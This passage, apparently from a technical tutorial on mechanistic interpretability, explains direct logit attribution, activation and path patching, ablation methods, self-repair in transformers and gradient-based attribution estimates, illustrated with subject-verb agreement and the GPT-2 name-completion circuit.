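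A head can pick up the subject's grammatical number without attending to the subject, since an earlier head may already have copied that information to the token "to" or "the". In Gemma 2B, the head with the largest effect on agreement attends broadly to the prompt, while a less influential head attends mainly to the subject.

Even when a head copies information about a word, its attention pattern does not show how the head uses that information. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes heads in a model that places digits in a grid. One head attends to the digits already placed in certain columns and lowers the logits of those digits for the other cells in the same column. One might have guessed from its attention pattern alone that it copies the digits to the output.

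Wang and colleagues used three kinds of evidence to show that certain heads copy names. The heads attended mainly to the right name. The more attention they gave to a name, the further their output pointed towards that name's logit (the correlation was above 0.81). Finally, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name by a head's $W_{OV}$ and the unembedding matrix. The name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases for each of the three main heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

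A similar test for agreement would multiply the vectors at "key" and "keys" by a head's $W_{OV}$ and check whether the results favour different verbs. Elhage and colleagues report that some heads copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words. But a head can fail this test and still pass on information about grammatical number, if only a later MLP layer turns that information into a preference for a verb.

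### Direct, indirect and total effect

Suppose the small model also has a head D, which copies the subject's number to "cabinet" along a direction at right angles to $d$, so its direct logit attribution is zero. MLP C reads this signal and favours the matching verb. Removing head D still cuts the logit difference after "The key to the cabinet" by more than half, from 2.30 to 1.10, because MLP C's contribution falls from +1.40 to +0.20.

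A component's direct effect is the part of its effect on the output that does not pass through any later component. Its indirect effect is the part that passes through later components, and its total effect is the two combined. If $\sigma$ is fixed, head D has a direct effect of 0, an indirect effect of 1.20 and a total effect of 1.20. Direct logit attribution estimates only the direct effect, so researchers need causal tests such as activation patching and path patching to find the indirect effect.

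Some papers define direct and indirect effects differently. Wang and colleagues call an effect indirect only if it passes through another attention head, so they count a path through MLP layers as direct. By their definition, the direct effect of head D is 1.20.

Direct effects add up to the logit difference when $\sigma$ is frozen, but total effects generally do not. Removing MLP C lowers the logit difference by 1.40 and removing head D lowers it by 1.20, but removing both lowers it by only 1.40 because head D acts entirely through MLP C.

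Components at positions before the last have a direct effect of zero. These include ten neurons that Yao and colleagues found at the subject's position in pythia-1b, which respond to plural nouns and can affect the verb only through an attention head. There may also be further steps between the subject and the verb. In the much smaller Pythia-70m, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one route that leads directly from the subject to the last token, and another on which some intermediate features (patterns in the model's activations) promote a later feature that selects plural verbs, while others inhibit it.

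A component's direct effect can also be larger than its total effect. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name only when the usual heads are missing. If removing a head with a share of 1.20 makes a backup head add 0.50, the logit difference falls by only 0.70.

Later components can erase most of a head's contribution. Dao, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that six heads in the third layer of a four-layer transformer removed most of the output of a head in the first layer. When they subtracted the first-layer head's output from what the later heads copy, most of the removal stopped. They then searched for prompts on which the first-layer head would have a high attribution score. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", where the head seemed to favour "bottom" over "top". The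 head's score stayed much the same when they replaced its input with unrelated text, so it could not have been using the words of the prompt.

Comparing the two prompts in a minimal pair would expose this head, since its contribution would hardly change between them. The comparison would miss a head that writes the subject's number along $d$ in an early layer if later heads then erase it. Scores for early heads are less reliable for this reason, and because early outputs may not yet be in the form that the unembedding matrix reads. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) tries to correct for a bias against early heads by using a tuned lens, a learned map from an intermediate layer's representations to those of the final layer.

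### A first ranking

Direct logit attribution takes little compute and is most useful for a first ranking of late components. The scores are most trustworthy for the last MLP layer. No later component can change or use that layer's output, so its direct and total effects are the same.

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) used the method in this way on 50 small models trained on a number theory problem, distinguishing elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. The second MLP layer contributed on average 3.2 times as much as the first and 7.5 times as much as an individual attention head, so the paper examined that layer's neurons more closely. The heads may still have been important, because the second MLP layer could have depended on information they brought from other positions.

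High-scoring neurons can also help find the components that feed them. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-3b answers questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?". They projected each neuron's output onto the difference between the unembedding vectors of "Yes" and "No", then used path patching to test which attention heads influenced the top neurons. One head in layer 24 was the main influence on a neuron that strongly favoured "Yes", and another head in the same layer was the main influence on a neuron that strongly favoured "No".

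## Activation patching and path patching

Head D in the small model above has a direct logit attribution of zero, yet the model can't get the verb right without it. Researchers find components like this with activation patching, in which they copy an activation from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

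### The procedure and its score

Take "The key to the cabinet" as the clean prompt and "The keys to the cabinet" as the corrupted one. The steps are:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, save its activations and record the logit difference between "is" and "are".
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference again.
3. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but replace one activation, such as one head's output at "cabinet", with its saved value from the clean run. Let everything after it recompute as usual.
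4. Record the new logit difference.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other layers, positions and components, and do the same for many pairs of prompts.

One experiment thus takes three forward passes, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes. The first two can be reused for every patch on the same pair, so patching each further activation requires only one more pass.

The usual score is the normalised recovery, the fraction of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

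$$R = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}.$$

Each term is a logit difference. If it is +2.30 on the clean prompt, −2.30 on the corrupted prompt and +0.46 after the patch, the patch has moved it by 2.76 of the 4.60 between the two prompts, so the recovery is 60%. A patch with no effect scores 0%, and one that fully restores the clean output scores 100%. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%. When averaging over prompt pairs, it is safer to average the logit differences first and then divide once. In an average of ratios, a pair whose clean and corrupted runs barely differ has a denominator near zero and can dominate the result.

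A recovery of 60% does not mean that the component performs 60% of the computation. The table shows the procedure applied to the small model from the last section, assuming that MLP C receives information about the subject's number only from head D, that the components do not otherwise affect each other, and that the normalisation stays fixed.

| Component restored | Logit difference after the patch | Recovery |
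|---|---|---|
| Head A | +0.10 | 52% |
| Head B | −3.10 | −17% |
| MLP C | +0.70 | 65% |
| Head D | +0.70 | 65% |

Head D now scores as high as MLP C. The four recoveries add up to 165% because restoring head D and restoring MLP C bring back the same signal at two points.

Control patches help show that a recovery is specific. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two. One patches the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions. The other patches the circuit's heads with activations from a prompt that follows the same rule with different words. For subject-verb agreement, that prompt could be "The door to the cabinet". If its activations restore "is" about as well as those from "The key to the cabinet", the patched heads carry the noun's number and not its identity.

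### From the residual stream to single neurons

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large patches and moving on to smaller ones. Researchers often begin by replacing the whole residual stream at one position after one layer, then repeat this across layers and positions to map the recovery.

The architecture determines some of this map. Replacing the stream at the subject before the first layer turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so recovery is 100%. Replacing it at "cabinet" after the last layer also gives 100%, because the logits depend on nothing else. At the first "The", recovery is always zero, since both runs are identical there. The experiment is needed to find the layers where recovery falls at the subject and rises at "cabinet". If most of this change happens between layers 8 and 10, the heads that carry the number forward are probably in those layers. High recovery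 at "to" or "the" would suggest that the signal passes through those positions before reaching "cabinet".

The next step is to patch the attention output and the MLP output of each layer separately. A residual-stream patch restores everything the model has written at that position so far, while these patches restore only what one layer adds. Researchers then divide the important attention layers into heads and the important MLP layers into neurons, and finally test the paths between these heads and neurons.

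The number of patches grows quickly as the patched components get smaller. In pythia-1b, which has sixteen layers, one pair of prompts whose runs can differ at four positions requires 64 patches of the residual stream, 512 of single heads and 524,288 of single neurons. Researchers therefore patch neurons only where the coarser steps found an effect, or use gradient-based estimates, which the next section explains.

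Patching can also separate a head's queries, keys and values. The head computes its attention weights by comparing a query vector at its own position with key vectors at the positions it can read, and it copies information from value vectors at those positions. *A Implies B* (2024) patched the three separately in Gemma-2-9B. The prompts were small logic problems with two rules and three facts, and the corrupted prompt asked about a different variable. One head had a large effect when its query was patched, so where it attended depended on the question. Another had a large effect only when its values were patched, which suggests that it attended to the same place in both prompts but copied different information.

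The same test would help explain a head that carries number to "cabinet". If the head attends to the subject in both prompts and copies its number, the effect should come through the values. If it attends more to plural nouns than to singular ones, the effect should come through the keys.

### Noising and denoising

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and measures how much of the original logit difference is lost, which tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain the behaviour.

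The results can differ. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C, and only C is connected to the output. C needs both A and B to work in an AND gate, but only one of them in an OR gate.

| Gate | Denoise A or B alone | Denoise C | Noise A or B alone | Noise C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | no effect | restores the behaviour | breaks the behaviour | breaks the behaviour |
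| C = A OR B | restores the behaviour | restores the behaviour | no effect | breaks the behaviour |

Noising therefore finds all three components of the AND gate but only C in the OR gate, where the intact input makes up for the damaged one. Denoising finds all three in the OR gate but only C in the AND gate. (The guide has a slip here: its line on noising the OR gate says that "denoising" C restores the output, where it should say that noising C breaks it.)

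Denoising can also miss the early steps of a mechanism. In another of their examples, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and predicts "Prize". Noising shows that the two embeddings, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's saved activation reflects the clean values of everything before it. Restoring only the head has no effect while the embedding of "Peace" is still corrupted.

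In subject-verb agreement tasks, either prompt can serve as the clean one. Copying an activation from the "keys" run into the "key" run is noising if "key" is the clean prompt and denoising if "keys" is. Patching in both directions matters more than which prompt is called clean.

Suppose two heads each move the subject's number to "cabinet", and a neuron that raises the probability of "are" activates if at least one of them signals a plural. Copying one head's output from the "keys" run into the "key" run activates the neuron and changes the verb. Copying that head's output from the "key" run into the "keys" run leaves the verb unchanged, because the second head still signals a plural. An average over both directions would show a moderate effect and hide the redundancy.

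### Zero, mean and resampled ablation

Ablation removes a component's information by replacing its activation, and it does not require a matched prompt. Zero ablation replaces the activation with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average over a set of prompts, and resampled ablation with its value on another prompt, often one drawn at random. Noising with a minimal pair is resampled ablation with a carefully chosen prompt.

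Suppose a later neuron reads a head's output along one direction, where the head writes 6.2 after a singular subject and 3.8 after a plural one. Zero ablation changes this value to 0, which is far from both, so the neuron may respond abnormally for reasons unrelated to grammatical number. Mean ablation over a balanced set of prompts changes it to 5.0, which removes the information about number and keeps what the two cases share. Activation patching replaces the output with its value from the opposite prompt, so a singular prompt gives 3.8 instead of 6.2. This shift of 2.4 is twice the 1.2 shift from mean ablation, so effect sizes from the two methods are not directly comparable.

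Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small. They suggest that later components may rely on the average activation as if it were a constant. The results of mean ablation also depend on which prompts are averaged. Averaging over the task prompts would have preserved what those prompts share, including the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task. They therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, separately for each sentence template, so that the averages kept the grammatical role of each position.

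Resampled values are ones the component actually produces, but they may not fit the rest of the run, and they vary from sample to sample. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used values from 15 other prompts for each ablation because single replacements had widely varying effects.

Ablation also affects the final normalisation. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated a head in Pythia-160M and examined the 2% of tokens where it most strongly favoured the correct token. Ablation reduced the normalisation factor, and so amplified the remaining logits, on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating a head in the last layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had favoured that token. Zero ablation did not always have such extreme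 effects, but Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding it or freezing the normalisation during the ablation.

### Path patching

Patching head D and patching MLP C gave the same recovery, but this does not show that head D acts through MLP C. Head D might also write directly to the output, with MLP C only strengthening or weakening the signal. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases because a change to head D reaches every later component.

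Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one component (the sender) passes to another (the receiver). With the noising direction, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save all activations.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value. Hold all other components between the sender and the receiver at their clean values.
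3. Save the input that the receiver gets in this run. It differs from the clean input only by what the sender contributes directly.
4. Run the clean prompt once more and give the receiver the saved input. Leave the sender and everything else before the receiver clean, and let everything after the receiver recompute.
5. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched clean run.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect on the output. Wang and colleagues held only the attention heads fixed in step 2 and let the MLP layers recompute, so they count a route through an MLP as direct.

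The table shows how this would distinguish two versions of the small model. In both, replacing head D's output with its value from the "keys" run lowers the logit difference by 3.00.

| What the patch changes | Fall if head D acts only through MLP C | Fall if MLP C only amplifies head D |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that reads head D | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The path from head D to the output | 0 | 2.00 |
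| The path from head D to MLP C | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. Consider a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, the network computes

$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ occurs four times, once for each path through the network. To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, researchers replace only the $x$ inside $f_0$ in the term $f_1(f_0(x) + x)$ with a different input. If the network's output stays the same, that path is unimportant. The number of paths doubles with each layer, so a network with sixteen layers has 65,536 paths even if each layer counts as a single unit. Researchers therefore test sets of paths that they have reason to think are important.

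Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction heads in this way. These heads help a model continue text that has occurred before, for example by completing "N" as "Nathan" when that name came up earlier. According to the explanation, an earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head attends to tokens whose mark matches the current token.

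One test of the standard explanation of induction heads used a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. For each path into the induction heads, the test replaced the input if the explanation did not mention that path. A score of 0% means the explanation does no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant, and 100% means it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The standard explanation scored 28.2%. Allowing other first-layer heads to process the tokens involved raised the score to 48.6%. The explanation had identified the right heads but left out many of the paths through which they get their information.

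### From a sweep to a circuit in GPT-2 small

In 2022, Wang and colleagues used path patching on a 2019 model to find the 26-head circuit mentioned earlier. Some of their conclusions have since changed, but the work still shows clearly how a series of patches can identify a circuit.

The task is to complete a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once, here "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name on 99.3% of such prompts, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts have three unrelated names, so no name is repeated and there is no single right answer.

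They began at the output and worked backwards. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits revealed three heads that strongly favoured the right name and two that opposed it. The first three attend to a name and copy it, so the next question was what makes them attend to "Mary". Patching the paths into their queries revealed four heads that steer their attention away from "John". Patching the paths into the values of those four heads led to heads that detect the repeated name, and one more step led to the heads on which some of these depend. The full circuit has seven classes:

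| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 3 | attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | signal the same repetition using the marks of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | steer the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | copy the name they attend to, normally "Mary" |
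| Negative name mover | 2 | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | take over much of the copying when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues tested what the S-inhibition heads pass on by replacing the heads' outputs with those from prompts that differed in one respect. With different names in the same positions, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When the first two names swapped places but "John" remained the repeated name, it fell to −0.99. The heads' outputs therefore carry information about both which name is repeated and where it first occurred, and the position has the larger effect.

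The circuit covers 1.1% of the model's combinations of heads and token positions. With the other heads replaced by their averages, it kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But Wang and colleagues left all the MLP layers intact in this test, and in a separate experiment the model could not do the task without the MLP layers after the first. The result therefore shows that the other heads add little, but not that attention heads do the task alone. This matters for agreement, where individual neurons may also contribute.

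Their own checks also showed that the circuit was incomplete. They searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found some for which the two logit differences were as much as 3.09 apart. Rushing and Nanda later reported that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated, so they are probably not a separate class of heads that serve only as backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that results like the 87% also depend on the type of ablation, which the section on testing a candidate circuit discusses. Researchers have applied the same approach to much larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters in *A Implies B*.

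### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They ablated all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads were now doing more to raise the logit difference in favour of the right name, and one of the two negative name movers had switched from lowering it to raising it. They classed the eight heads with an effect above 2% as backup heads, a threshold they call arbitrary.

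Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair, and it can make an important component look unimportant. The name movers write most of the answer in the intact model, but someone who relied on that ablation alone would conclude that they hardly matter.

McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network. The Chinchilla model was trained without it, so dropout cannot be the general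 explanation.

Rushing and Nanda studied single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, mostly in later layers, but it was unreliable, since compensation for the same head could be almost absent on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another.

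Some of the compensation comes from the normalisation. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no head or MLP layer comes after them. Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and ablating a head shrinks the normalisation factor, so that every logit grows by 2%. This adds 0.30 to the right token's logit and offsets more than half of a lost contribution of 0.5. The same growth would add only about 0.05 to a logit difference of 2.30. On average, the change in normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, which Rushing and Nanda treat as a rough figure.

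Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response. The logit therefore falls by only 0.3, even though nothing has taken over the head's work. A few neurons often accounted for much of the compensation in the last MLP layer, but these neurons varied from prompt to prompt.

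Recent work suggests that such cancellation is common even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written, and the correction grew or shrank with the previous layer's output. GPT-2 did not show this pattern. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that heads in the name-completion task also oppose each other before any ablation, and that the seven heads there that fitted its account were all counterweights rather than dormant spares. "Self-repair" may therefore be a misleading name for much of the effect, but ablation underestimates a component's direct contribution either way.

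How much this matters depends on the purpose. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that if 70% of a large effect is restored, the remaining 30% is usually still visible. Rushing and Nanda add that a few components tend to be far more important than the rest, so a circuit search will normally still find them. The search is more likely to miss components near the threshold and those that are almost fully compensated for on a narrow set of prompts, as in the name-completion task.

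A simple way to check for compensation is to compare a component's direct logit attribution with the effect of ablating it. If a head contributes 1.20 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.40, something else has compensated for the other 0.80. Repeating the attribution with the head ablated shows which later components' contributions have changed. Researchers can then ablate these components together with the head and see whether the behaviour fails.

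*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) turns the last step into a systematic search by comparing how each remaining head behaves before and after removing the main ones. On the name-completion task, a randomly chosen backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% when the heads were ablated one at a time. But the user must specify the main heads, so the method cannot help if compensation has hidden those too.

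Comparing attribution with ablation also fails for components with no direct effect, such as head D or a neuron at the subject's position, because their attribution is zero whether or not something compensates for them. If two heads can each carry the subject's number to "cabinet", only patching both at once will show that the verb depends on them.

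## Gradient estimates and automated circuit search

Patching every neuron in pythia-1b at every position where the runs can differ takes 524,288 forward passes for a single pair of agreement prompts, because each activation needs its own pass. The 400 pairs that Yao and colleagues used in their search would take about 210 million. Researchers therefore estimate the effects with gradients first and patch only the components that look important.

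### Attribution patching

The usual estimate is attribution patching, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced as a linear approximation to activation patching. Let $M(a)$ be the output measure, such as the logit difference, as a function of one activation $a$ in the corrupted run. Denoising changes the measure by $M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}})$. The gradient $\nabla M$ gives the rate at which the measure changes as each number in $a$ changes slightly. If that rate stayed the same all the way from the corrupted value to the clean one, the effect would be

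$$M(a_{\text{clean}}) - M(a_{\text{corr}}) \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corr}}) \cdot \nabla M(a_{\text{corr}}).$$

A backward pass computes gradients by applying the chain rule from the output towards the input. In training, it provides the gradients of the weights. Here researchers keep the gradients of the activations, and one backward pass yields all of them:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
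2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, save the activations and compute the logit difference.
3. Run a backward pass from that logit difference and save the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, multiply the difference between its two activations by the gradient, and add up the products.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 in the clean run and 0.2 in the corrupted run, and the gradient is 0.5. Its estimated effect is 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9, or about 20% of the 4.60 gap between the two prompts in the running example.

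A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes. For a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position would take 30,000 times as much compute. He calls the comparison somewhat unfair, since someone using exact patching would start with large parts of the model and skip most of the rest.

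Unlike direct logit attribution, the gradient includes every route through later components. Head D in the small model, which affects the verb only through MLP C, therefore gets a score, and a neuron at the position of "keys" can get one too. The scores of heads in one layer add up to the score of that layer's attention output, but scores from different layers should not be added, because a later head may pass on what an earlier one wrote.

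Noising works the same way but uses the gradient from the clean run. The two directions use gradients at different points, so their estimates can differ even though both swap the same two values.

### From components to edges

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy proposed in 2023, scores the connections between components. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, write the score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ as

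$$g(u \to v) = (z_u^* - z_u) \cdot \nabla_v M,$$

where $z_u$ is the output of $u$ in the run under study, $z_u^*$ is its output on the other prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the gradient at the input of $v$. The score estimates what would happen if only $v$ received the changed output of $u$. It can therefore separate a head that writes directly to the output from one that acts through an MLP layer, as path patching does. The three passes above already provide everything the formula needs. And because each later component reads from the same residual stream, the scores of all the edges leaving $u$ add up to the attribution score of $u$ itself.

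The number of edges grows quickly with model size. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491, because it has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, and each head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) scored all the edges with EAP on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds on one GPU.

### When the gradient misleads

The approximation fails when the gradient changes between the two activations. For example, if the metric is $M(a) = \tanh(a)$, patching $a$ from 3 to 0 changes the metric by $\tanh(0) - \tanh(3) = -0.995$. The tanh function rises steeply near zero but is almost flat beyond 2, much as the output of a later part of a network might stop changing once its input is large enough. The slope at $a = 3$ is only 0.0099, so attribution patching estimates the change as −3 × 0.0099 = −0.030, which makes a component that accounts for nearly the whole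 output look irrelevant.

The slope is larger along the way, so an average over the path gives a better estimate. In fact, writing $\delta$ for the change in the activation, the average is exact:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \delta \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla M(a + t\delta)\, dt.$$

This is the idea behind integrated gradients, an older method for explaining predictions. In the example, the slopes at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.027, 0.181 and 0.786. Their average is 0.331, which gives an estimate of −0.994.

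Averaging gradients separately for each component takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points per head would take 10,240 backward passes for every prompt. EAP-IG instead moves all the activations together from their values in one run to their values in the other, and averages the gradients over a handful of points. The number of backward passes then depends on the number of points, not the number of edges. But Zhang and Wang point out that EAP-IG doesn't estimate the effect of patching one component alone, because every other component changes at the same time.

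AtP*, which Kramár and colleagues proposed in 2024, addresses two sources of error in gradient estimates, one of which is saturation in the attention softmax. Suppose a head attends to two tokens and the first has a score 5 higher, which gives it a weight of 0.993. A patch that makes the scores equal lowers the weight to 0.5, a change of −0.493, but the gradient estimate is only −0.033. AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the patched queries or keys and uses the gradient only for the computation after them.

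The other error is cancellation. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference directly and subtracts 0.7 through a later layer. If the gradient overstates the second effect as 1.0, the head's score is zero. AtP* repeats the backward pass with different layers blocked, so two routes that cancel in the full gradient do not cancel in every pass.

Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, took the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes a score back from the output and tries to keep its total constant from layer to layer. Ordinary gradients can lose or double-count some of this total, and each rule deals with one way in which that happens:

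| Part of the model | Source of error | What RelP does |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | centring and rescaling cancel much of the score | treats the scale as a constant |
| Attention | the weights also depend on the input | treats the weights as constants |
| Activation function, such as GELU | the slope differs from the ratio of output to input | uses the ratio |
| Product of two values in a gated MLP | the gradient counts both factors in full | halves the result |

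In the tanh example, the third rule uses the ratio at $a = 3$, which is 0.995/3, or 0.332. Multiplying it by −3 gives −0.995, which is exactly right because the patch takes $a$ to zero. The rule can also overestimate the change. If the patch took $a$ from 3 to 1, the true change would be −0.233, but the rule would give −0.663.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with exact patching on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the exact effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs, possibly in part because holding the attention weights constant ignores any effect a component has by changing where later heads attend. RelP needs no more computation than attribution patching, but the user must choose suitable rules for each architecture. Rezaei Jafari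 and colleagues also applied RelP to subject-verb agreement, which a later section covers.

### Measuring and correcting the error

Zhang and Wang studied where the error comes from. A second-order expansion adds a term for how the gradient itself changes:

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to the activation. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Because $M$ includes all the computation between the component and the output, $H$ reflects the curvature of the whole downstream network.

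Zhang and Wang found that the error in gradient estimates does not come from the component's own nonlinearity, such as a neuron's activation function. In three model families, the curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

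They use the omitted term to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate $\hat\Delta$:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top} H \delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

A value near zero suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate. The value is about 3 in the tanh example.

The score works best as a rough screen. Among 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large.

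Adding the omitted term corrects the estimate. The full Hessian is far too large to compute, but the correction needs only its product with $\delta$. The first backward pass gives the gradient, and a second differentiates the dot product of that gradient with $\delta$ to get $H\delta$. In Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

One correction is not enough when the curvature changes along the path. In the tanh example, the correction adds −0.088 and brings the estimate only to −0.118. The multi-step version divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and computes a new gradient and correction at the start of each. The remaining error should then shrink roughly in proportion to $1/K^2$.

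| Method | Estimated change in tanh(a) from a = 3 to a = 0 |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.030 |
| One corrected step | −0.118 |
| Three corrected steps | −0.898 |
| Five corrected steps | −0.977 |
| Average gradient at three midpoints | −0.994 |
| Exact patching | −0.995 |

Averaging gradients does better than the corrections here, and with fewer passes. The two were closer in Zhang and Wang's experiments, where five corrected steps tied with ten-point averaging on seven of nine tasks and did better on two, using equal compute. The correction has a stronger case in large models, where they estimate that averaging separately for each head takes about 25 GPU-days per task, compared with 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for a single correction. Some of this saving comes from handling all the heads in one combined product. Each head's part of that product also contains interactions with other heads,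 so it is not quite the correction for patching that head alone.

Zhang and Wang tested models from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B. The correction cut the median error for attention heads by 72% in Pythia-410M (from 4.1% to 1.1%) and by 90% in Qwen2.5-1.5B (from 5.4% to 0.5%). The small errors before correction, and the 45.4% error for the residual stream in Pythia-410M, support Nanda's observation that attribution patching works well for small activations such as head outputs and badly for large ones. For neurons, patching the input to the activation function gave errors of about 35% in two Pythia models, which the correction cut by 56 to 67%. Patching the neuron's output gave errors of only 4 to 6%, which the correction hardly changed.

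A median over all heads mostly reflects heads with little effect. The next table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Ten-point averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
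| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too costly |

The correction nearly removes the error on name completion in GPT-2 and Llama, but barely helps on facts. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. Averaging also leaves a puzzling amount of error, since it should approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. On the Pythia task, going from 10 to 35 points raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%, which suggests that using too few points doesn't explain all of it.

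These experiments also differ from the setup recommended for agreement. The metric was the log probability of the right token, and for facts and years the corrupted prompt had a random token in one position. When Zhang and Wang used meaningful swaps, such as between the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, a single correction still cut the average error by 54% in GPT-2 and 59% in Pythia-410M.

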